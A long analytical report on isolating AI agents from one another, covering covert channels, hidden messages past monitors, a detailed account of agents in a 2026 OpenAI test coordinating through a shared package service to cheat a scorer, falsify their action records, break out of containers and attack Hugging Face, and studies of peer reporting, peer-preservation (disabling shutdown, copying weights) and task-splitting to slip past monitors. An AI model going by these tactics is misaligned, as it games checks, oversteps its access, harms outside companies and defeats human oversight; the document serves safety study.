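Each measure leaves something that two agents share, and anything they share could become a covert channel if one agent can affect it and the other can notice. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes these channels as typically a side effect of software that works properly. A cache is supposed to make repeated requests faster, and a server is supposed to slow down for one user when another needs it. Fixing bugs therefore won't solve the problem. The company has to stop the sharing, make its effects look the same whatever the agents do, or add enough noise to slow the signal.

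The last option leaves a channel with some capacity, usually measured in bits per second. How much this matters depends on what the agents need to send. Suppose the company limits a channel to one bit per minute. Uncompressed, 500 characters of cheating code is about 4,000 bits, which would take almost three days to send. A count of how many of 100 agents have already misbehaved takes only seven bits, or seven minutes, and a prearranged signal to start takes one bit, or one minute.

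A capacity limit defends much better against contagion, where the content itself has to get through, than against a cascade or collusion. Even against contagion, it works only if the receiving agent couldn't easily have worked out the content from a short hint.

Agents can also hide messages in text they are allowed to send. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reviews mathematical results showing that, under certain assumptions, a monitor that only reads the text cannot tell that it contains anything hidden. Only some of the methods require the agents to share a secret key beforehand. None comes with a general guarantee against a monitor that changes the text, so rewording every message can help. However, a signal that depends on the meaning could survive, and in earlier experiments that the paper cites, rewording made the agents' work noticeably worse.

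### Why a small leak can be enough

Schroeder de Witt's main argument is that limiting how much information agents can exchange need not limit the harm they can do together. The argument starts with Lampson's customer, who has given up on closing every channel and has instead limited how much can leak. The customer now knows that the owner can learn at most the capacity of each message multiplied by the number of messages.

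A limit of a few leaked bits is reassuring if the service is an ordinary program. Such a program isn't designed to pick out the most damaging data, and a few random bits from a long record are nearly worthless. But if the service and its owner are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what they want and what the other will do, the service can use those bits to leak the most harmful fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

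The owner must know which question the bit answers. Communicating the question would normally take more bits. But if the two share enough knowledge of the world, the same question may stand out to both of them as a focal point, as described in the discussion of collusion. The channel then has to carry only the answer, and a single bit may be enough.

For a firebreak, the harm is more likely to come from what agents do than from what they learn. Suppose a company has limited the leak between agents A and B to one bit a night. A can tell whether the monitor is running, and B would copy confidential files to an outside computer if it knew nobody was watching. One bit is too little for A to send B even a line of its notes, but it is enough to tell B that the monitor is off.

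Schroeder de Witt accepts that the agents' shared knowledge works like a codebook, but argues that calling this only data compression overlooks that the agents choose what to keep by how much damage it can do. In his account, Lampson's limits on information still hold, but keeping the amount of information small doesn't ensure that the harm is small.

That step is valid if at least one of three extra assumptions is true.

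| Assumption | Where it might hold |
|---|---|
| The sender is not strategic | Ordinary software, and perhaps agents too weak to plan |
| The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful question | Different models with no shared files and no history together |
| The channel carries less information than the answer contains | Cases where the harm requires many facts, such as copying a whole database |

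The third assumption is hard to meet when one fact is enough. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, and less when one answer is much more likely. If the monitor fails on 1% of nights, A's answer contains only about 0.08 bits a night on average. The company would have to reduce the channel's capacity below that, which is close to removing the channel.

A firebreak can do the most about the second assumption. Copies of one model may share focal points, but they don't automatically coordinate. If two copies pick the same code word 64% of the time, as in the earlier example, and are equally likely to agree on the question, both choices match only about 41% of the time. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary work suggesting that agents coordinate on compatible schemes more reliably when they share files or other objects, meet repeatedly and have common knowledge. Giving agents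 separate storage and changing their partners often should therefore make a capacity limit more useful.

He expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. Monitors will improve too, but he argues that this mostly helps them find and narrow channels, while agents get better at using whatever channels remain. Agents that can verify one another's identity would also defeat a common test, in which an overseer pretends to be a fellow conspirator to see whether an agent responds.

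The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Much of the argument rests on older game theory, which had already shown that a small signal can coordinate a group. The paper gives a good reason not to treat a low leak rate as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how often real agents would find the same harmful question. Schroeder de Witt suggests changing agents' incentives and controlling what becomes common knowledge among them, though he admits it is unclear how to control common knowledge. He also recommends designing systems so that hidden communication cannot cause unacceptable harm. In the example, the company could remove B's access to outside computers, which would be sandboxing rather than a firebreak.

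### What isolation costs

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" for the observed trade-off in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but make agents collaborate less efficiently and do their tasks less well. The phrase appears in the title of a 2025 paper by Peigné and colleagues. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, also cites that paper. The term covers more than firebreaks, since an agent that distrusts every message may work badly even if it can see everything.

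Costa and colleagues provide some of the most detailed figures on how much hiding information reduces agents' performance. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 97 office and banking tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate tests.

| Arrangement | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
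|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees everything, no rules enforced | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Agent sees everything, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Agent sees no untrusted data, rules enforced | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% with no protection to 50% with FIDES, which hides data selectively. Enforcing the rules without hiding anything lowered completion further, to 42%, because the agent could do little else after reading its first untrusted email.

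Some tasks failed because GPT-4o often confused the names that stood for hidden data. With o1, a later model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better still. But some tasks would fail with any model, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules exist to prevent.

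Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like this are unfair, because the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything it did, while the protected agent gets no approvals. Many companies already require a person to approve risky actions, so the researchers, several of whom also worked on FIDES, counted how many approvals an agent needed for the tasks it completed. Basic information-flow control cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks.

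They then told the agent what the labels and rules were, made it explain why it needed hidden data before opening that data, and let it ask the user to vouch for the data. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. When no approvals were given, the new agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and in the best case it needed about half as many approvals overall. A company could similarly tell its agents where the firebreaks are so they don't waste time on blocked routes, but this would also help a misbehaving agent look for the gaps.

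These experiments hid outside data from single agents, so they don't directly measure how much agents would lose if they were hidden from one another. They do suggest that the loss would depend on whether an agent needs another's work. On a second set of tasks, where the right steps never depended on the hidden data, Kolluri and colleagues' agent needed no approvals. The invoice and code agents, which never need each other's work, should likewise lose little behind a firebreak. An agent whose next step depends on what another agent has found would lose much more.

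## The OpenAI message board of 2026: isolation that failed

From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another through a shared package service, much like the cache in the earlier example. They turned the service into a message board. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The episode is probably the best-documented failure of anything close to an observation firebreak.

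Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concentrates on 7–13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public details from their report.

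### How the agents found one another

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a separate computing environment, and restricted its internet access. To install software, the agents used Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. Many of them logged in with the same credentials, and runs shared writable storage even though their containers were separate.

OpenAI says these controls were meant to prevent unauthorised internet traffic and to show what each model did on the network. Its list of risks does not mention agents seeing one another. The outside researchers describe the agents as "meant to be fully isolated", but OpenAI doesn't seem to have specified what the isolation had to hide. In that respect, the isolation was more like the two folders that a programmer never happened to connect than a deliberate firebreak.

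On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credentials already let them write files, so they didn't have to break in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

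In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. Heavy use by the agents took Artifactory down late on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the flaws it had found and switched to a newly built copy of the service, which erased every message.

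Testing resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, less than three days after the new copy went online, agents were posting messages again. This time they wrote them in the names of folders, which they could create with only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI had closed the route to administrator access, but one agent could still change something that another could read.

The board also reappeared more than once. Agents started one on the afternoon of 8 July, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, set up the one that most of them used. This agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that many other agents were using Artifactory at the same time, and realised it could ask them for help. Artifactory's cache revealed more than the one in the earlier example, because it let agents see what others had fetched. Within three hours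 of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours the board contained a method for working out the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the research paper on the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most activity on the board then went into finding ways to deceive the scorer.

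On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others left their own projects to join in. Most hoped to learn how the scorer worked. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. The agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

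A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

The numbers that news reports repeated come from the outside investigation and cover only part of this story.

| Number | What it counts |
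|---|---|
| At least tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in its ExploitGym experiments from 7 July |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board, 8–13 July |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on that board in the same period |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 533 | Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% of which joined it |

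These figures exclude the board of May and June, some traffic on smaller boards, and everything after 13 July. Many of the 1,200 agents had stopped before the attack began, and almost all of those still active joined it, so the figures do not mean that 500 agents saw the attack and declined.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and warn that it probably made others. The data seems nearly complete, since they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

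### What the agents could see at each stage

| Period | What an agent could see of the others |
|---|---|
| As OpenAI intended | Nothing |
| 12 May to 4 July | Notes and requests, and by late June also commands, results and credentials |
| After the rebuild of 6 July | Packages that others had fetched, but no messages |
| 8 to 10 July | Calls for help, cheating methods, shared files and assignments |
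| 11 to 13 July | All of these, plus working methods of attack, stolen credentials and who was doing which part of the attack |

The agents first learned that other agents existed. In Vaid's experiments, merely knowing about teammates had almost no effect on cheating, but here it mattered a great deal because it gave a stuck agent a reason to write to the others. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the agents' messages to one another but not the clue that other agents existed.

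No agent could report its own score, because its run ended when it submitted its answer. Some agents set up scripts to send information back to the board after they had finished, and one of these revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. But the agents never found a reliable way to get past the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

That gap may have made matters worse. OpenAI did not run the check the agents feared, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag they had already worked out. If the others had seen one such answer accepted, most would probably have copied it, as most agents did in one of Vaid's experiments. More agents would have cheated on the test, but they would have had much less reason to attack another company.

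### What seeing peers changed

The best evidence of contagion comes from a side project in which some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions, so that the scorer would see a legitimate solution. At least three seem to have managed this separately before the afternoon of 9 July. One of them then crashed its own run, the other two do not appear to have posted ready-to-use code, and their methods did not spread. That afternoon another agent posted a package that anyone could run. By the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their record, and at least 96 eventually did. The researchers reconstructed the times, so the order of events could be wrong. If it is right, few agents could invent the trick, but many more were willing to use it once they saw it.

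The attack on Hugging Face spread in a similar way. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% once an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One of Granovetter's cascades could produce this curve, but it would look much the same if every agent had simply responded to a promising new method. The sharp rise soon after the method appeared slightly favours contagion, although later agents could also see that hundreds of others were already attacking.

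Some agents did treat their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Nobody has counted how often this happened. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, with several labels allowed for each.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
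|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The table shows that almost every agent thought the attack might help it with its own task. None of the labels covers following other agents' example, so the table can't show how much of the attack was a cascade in Kuran's or Granovetter's sense.

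Agents also took orders from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent. It had introduced itself as having the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder, whose budget was running low, sent it a file of findings, and it took over the founder's research. Without the board, the limit on a run's length would also have limited how far its cheating could get.

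The most surprising behaviour was collusion by agents that were about to end their runs. Under the models in the earlier section, agents collude only if they expect later rewards or punishments from their partners, and an agent about to finish can expect neither. Yet coordinators on the board recruited agents whose budgets were nearly spent, asking them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and several accepted. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Explicit trades of favours were rare, and the researchers noticed no agents that took from the board while contributing only to their own tasks.

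If this is typical, changing agents' partners often or delaying what they learn about one another would reduce collusion less than the price-fixing models suggest. The sacrifices were not entirely selfless, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. The agent that first proposed sending information back after submission deleted its script minutes before it finished, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

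Two smaller observations support Schroeder de Witt's warning about narrow channels. Agents often immediately understood short, cryptic messages that had too little context for an outsider. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. On 13 July, after cases of mistaken identity, agents also began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures would have made it harder for an overseer to test the agents by posing as one of them, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

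### Whether any agent objected or reported

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

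On one occasion, an agent with access to someone else's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. A firebreak would have prevented this veto, as it would have removed the warnings in Vaid's experiments, but it would also have removed the board where the first agent learned what to attack.

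No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and some saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Others reported to the board instead. One agent found a private key in a log and posted an urgent call for the group to contain the leak, which the group itself had probably caused.

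The agents could observe one another, which might have replaced an overseer, but they made almost no reports. This doesn't rule out honest agents policing others, because the main model had learned to cheat during training and the agents had no obvious way to reach a person. Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, told some agents about an auditor.

### Peers or earlier habits

The agents had strong reasons to misbehave even without the message board. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the model's training, it found that cheating had increased over time, as had attempts to probe parts of the system that the model was not supposed to touch. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely.

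No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part.

Some agents clearly breached security boundaries on their own. On 13 May, an agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file. On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their containers. OpenAI's report does not suggest that the agents in either case had to learn the idea from the board.

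OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this is partly why they also communicated through improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

The rebuild of 6 July erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks this kind of experience probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a board more obvious. If so, this was contagion through training data, the slowest of the routes described earlier. Better barriers in May might have prevented it, but no barrier between the July agents could have undone it.

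Nobody has published a controlled test of the board's effect, which would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. The outside researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had already restricted access to it. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board cannot serve as a comparison group either, since many had easier tasks or smaller budgets. The best evidence that the board made a difference is the milestones that the agents reached together, because some of the experiments, such as sending information back after submission, would have been useless to an agent working alone.

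There is also some evidence that instructions matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software from its coding product instead of the brief, generic instructions it gives research models. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Like the warning in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, this change would lower the reproduction number without limiting what agents can see of one another's activity. OpenAI did not report how it would affect agents that could see hundreds of others attacking.

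### Which monitoring was off, and which signals OpenAI missed

The agents ran without several of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. It also left out the usual safety instructions and the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had aimed them mainly at its staff's use of coding agents and less at research runs like these.

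This matters for one-way visibility because the overseer had full access, as shown in the visibility table, but almost nobody was reading the records. OpenAI recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, and the agents were very open in their reasoning about cheating.

People at OpenAI still noticed parts of the problem several times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders identified the board and linked it to the test. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they treated this as a security breach to repair. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not know about the board then, or did not see why it mattered.

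The people who had seen the agents communicating were not the people who decided whether to restart the tests, so an unwanted firebreak had formed among the overseers. OpenAI also had no rule requiring a stop when supposedly separate agents made contact. It describes the behaviour as not fitting neatly into either its safety or its security procedures. Each alert led staff to a specific fault, such as network scanning or a stolen administrator account, but fixing the fault did not stop the agents from communicating.

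### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. It first blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and then removed the service from that research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all use and training of the main model. The day before these repairs began, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used them to regain administrator access.

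OpenAI's longer-term plan has several parts that affect what agents can see or do to one another.

| Area | Stated change |
|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk agents run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls |
| Shared services | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that could offer a way around these controls |
| Monitoring | Monitors read agents' reasoning in training and testing, with the goal of covering every run in which a model has tools |
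| Response | Severe alerts page staff at any hour, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Escalation | Unauthorised coordination between agents or runs becomes one of the triggers for a response |
| Training | Models learn to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels |

Most of the isolation measures concern the internet, so they are closer to a better sandbox than to an observation firebreak. The measure on shared services is the exception, though its stated aim is to protect the boundary as a whole. OpenAI does not promise that each agent will have its own package service, or that one agent's requests will have no visible effect on another's. If agents still share a cache, the next group could discover one another the way this group did.

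The escalation rule may be more useful, because it would have applied in May. OpenAI claims its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and the outside researchers did not examine the planned changes.

OpenAI has since said it does not believe developers across the industry have "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026, *Deviant Machines*).

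### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour within weeks. From 25 to 28 July, it ran hacking tests with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lemieux and Abouzeid report 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In one case, agents invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The count covers unauthorised actions of every kind, so it does not show how often agents coordinated.

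Anderson describes runs of Anthropic's model coordinating through public code repositories and other agents' GitHub accounts, which suggests that OpenAI's training was not the only cause. But the UK case involved far fewer agents, and nothing on the scale of OpenAI's board.

The channel was also harder to close. OpenAI could delete its package service, but the Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, and neither the Institute nor the developers could remove GitHub. Separate computers and private storage would not have helped, because the agents shared a public website. The Institute could have made outside sites read-only, but some realistic hacking tasks would no longer have worked. It could instead have run the agents one at a time, but later agents could still have found what earlier ones had left.

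Agents don't always need help from other agents to reach outside systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid also summarise four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises even though they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. A firebreak might limit how many agents copy such an act, but if a single agent can carry it out alone, only a sandbox or a monitor can prevent the first occurrence.

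## What oversight loses when agents cannot see one another

Some agents object to what they see other agents do. Behind an observation firebreak, they can't report another agent's misconduct, check its work, or notice when several innocent-looking actions add up to something harmful. A company would lose little by hiding agents from one another if they all behaved like those on OpenAI's message board. Almost every agent still active there joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found none that alerted a human.

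### Reporting a colleague

Ozer and colleagues had a scripted teammate admit to cheating in the team chat. Of 420 agents, 126 told the user about it in their final reports.

| Model | Agents that reported, no auditor mentioned | Agents that reported, told that an auditor read the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Each of the other five models | 0–20% | 0–20% |
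| All | 29.0% | 31.0% |

The two Claude models wrote 108 of the 126 reports, and the other five models reported the teammate in only 6% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never opened the chat, so they had nothing to report. A firebreak would have left the Claude agents with nothing to report either.

The agents that reported the cheating were also the safest to show it to, since the teammate's message led some DeepSeek agents to cheat but no Claude agents. A company could therefore let its Claude agents read the DeepSeek agents' work but not the other way round. Ozer and colleagues similarly suggest building teams that include both agents that readily report and agents that readily cheat. The reporting agents would hardly need to reply to their teammates. Only two agents, both Claude Opus, answered the cheater in the chat, urging it to tell its own user.

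This test was easy because the teammate confessed to cheating. Catching an agent that hid its cheating would be harder and would require seeing more than its messages.

Agents can also lose the habit of reporting. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in organisations made up of a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents shared a message board and could read one another's full records. They all received the same reward, based on the organisation's results. At ten points during the 200 training steps, the researchers ran three scenarios, 30 times each, in which agents had reason to alert someone outside the group.

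| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Engineers face a request to sign a doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

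The agents kept refusing to do harm themselves. None took control from the humans or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. They usually recognised the problem too. In the cyberattack scenario, which reconstructs the July 2026 incident, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, long after almost all of them had stopped sending alerts. An overseer who tested only whether agents refuse to misbehave would not have noticed that the alerts had stopped.

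Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. They also cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found that single agents blow the whistle less often when their tasks are more complex or when they have other options.

Agents can also discipline one another without telling anyone outside the group. In a game run by Zarov and colleagues, agents chose how much to pay into a common fund. Average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had and later fell to 31%. In a version that let agents punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. Agents can punish a free rider only if they can see who paid, so a firebreak would remove this kind of enforcement, just as it can stop price-fixers from punishing one another.

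Some agents not only stay silent about other agents' misconduct but actively protect them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, at least sometimes acted to protect another model against its user's wishes. The methods included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere. A firebreak would help here because an agent can't protect another agent it doesn't know about.

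There is no sign that any agent tried to stop or report the July attack. Anderson suggests this is because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This is a general problem with leaky firebreaks. Honest agents stay behind the barrier, so the only agents that see what others are doing are those that probe for gaps, and they are the least likely to report it.

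*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding agents for reporting collusion. An agent doing ordinary work could flag another agent's suspicious behaviour, such as competitors taking turns to win bids, and receive a bounty once an overseer had verified the report. Other agents would only monitor, and would be rewarded only for detecting collusion. Even uncertain reports might deter agents from colluding by raising the risk of getting caught. But these rewards can't help if agents can't see one another's activity.

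### How large a cell should be

Even if each agent rarely reports, a company might hope that a large enough cell will contain one that does. A toy model, which is an original illustration and not a published result, can test this idea.

Suppose one agent in a cell of *n* misbehaves, and each of the other *n* − 1 has a 2% chance of reporting it. If anyone reports, the overseer stops the misbehaviour before it affects any agent. If nobody does, it reaches all *n*. When the agents decide independently, the expected number of agents affected is

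*n* × 0.98<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

If the agents are instead copies of one model, and either all report or all stay silent, the chance of silence is 98% in any cell with at least two agents.

| Agents in the cell | Chance that nobody reports, if independent | Expected agents affected, if independent | Expected agents affected, if copies act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 8.3 | 9.8 |
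| 50 | 37% | 18.6 | 49.0 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 3.6 | 196.0 |

When agents act independently, medium-sized cells are worst. In a cell of 50, misbehaviour can reach many agents, and it goes unreported more than a third of the time. In a cell of 200, somebody almost always reports it, but a cell needs at least 280 agents to do better than complete isolation. When copies act together, the largest cells are worst, because misbehaviour can affect more agents and is no more likely to be reported.

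The evidence favours the assumption that copies act together, at least roughly. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, an agent's model was a far better predictor of whether it would report than the mention of an auditor was. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of copies behaving similarly in the same situation. In one, 30 agents started a software project at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. The July attack also fits the assumption. If each of the roughly 700 attackers had independently had a 2% chance of alerting a human, about 14 would have been expected to do so, and the chance that none did would have been less than one in a million.

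Copies don't behave identically, since some Claude agents failed to report and a few agents on other models did. They seem to share a tendency rather than every decision. But a shared tendency is enough to spoil the benefit of a large cell when the company doesn't know which way it goes. Suppose copies report 90% of the time in one situation out of 45, and never in the other 44. Each agent still reports 2% of the time on average, but in a cell of 200 the expected number affected is about 196.

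A few reliable reporters are more useful than many unreliable ones. If each agent reports more than half the time, even a cell of two does better than isolation. At 90%, the expected number affected in a cell of two is 0.2. In a cell of ten agents that each report 2% of the time, replacing one agent other than the offender with one that reports 90% of the time lowers the expected number from 8.3 to 0.9. It stays just under 1 even if the other eight act together.

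The model assumes that the overseer believes every report and acts at once, but OpenAI staff noticed the message board in June and let the test continue. It also assumes that unreported misbehaviour always reaches the whole cell, which makes large cells look more dangerous than they are if most agents ignore what they see.

### Checking one another's work

An agent that can't see its colleagues' work has to rely on their reports. Anthropic tested how well models detect a lying colleague by having an agent make 10–15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The agent depended on four scripted scouts for its facts. Their reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate, but the instructions did not mention that anyone might lie. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

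The agents could discover the liar only because the reports overlapped. If two scouts disagree, at least one is wrong, and it takes a third to suggest which. Suppose a scout lies in 30% of its reports, and half of them cover something that others also describe. Over 12 decisions, the chance that at least one lie meets a contradiction is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)<sup>12</sup> = 86%

If a firebreak reduces the overlap to a tenth of the reports, the chance falls to 31%. With no overlap, the chance is zero, however clever the agent is.

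A company might hide agents' files from one another but let them ask questions in a chat. Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that this would often fail. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that favored the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups went wrong because agents, though free to talk, didn't volunteer what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

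Checking became more common in Zarov and colleagues' organisations as training went on. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of agents hired as reviewers or testers doubled from 13% to 26%. Training rewarded results, so the increase suggests that reviews were useful, although the researchers did not measure how much the reviews contributed. So the agents were paying closer attention to one another's work while becoming less likely to tell outsiders what was wrong.

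Some checks still work with a firebreak in place. The company can give the same task to two agents in separate cells and have the overseer compare their answers. Neither agent can copy the other or give in to it, so their agreement is better evidence that the answer is right than agreement after a discussion would be. But the company pays for the work twice, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake. The method also doesn't suit tasks that should be done only once, such as sending a customer a refund.

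### Harm that shows only in the total

Suppose an alarm sounds when any one agent copies more than 100 customer records in a day. Four agents can copy 90 each, or 360 in total, without setting it off. Each agent's own activity looks normal, and so does the activity of any other agent it happens to see.

In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues studied attacks of this kind in a simulated AI laboratory. As more agents shared an attack, monitors that read each agent separately became less likely to catch any of the agents. The effect was stronger when a planner divided up the work. An agent busy with its own task would probably notice even less than these monitors, whose job was to look for attacks.

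Attackers sometimes create this kind of separation on purpose. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Splitting the work got it past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. More of the agents might have refused if they had seen the whole plan. In the browser tests described earlier, agents refused more often when they could see a user's whole request.

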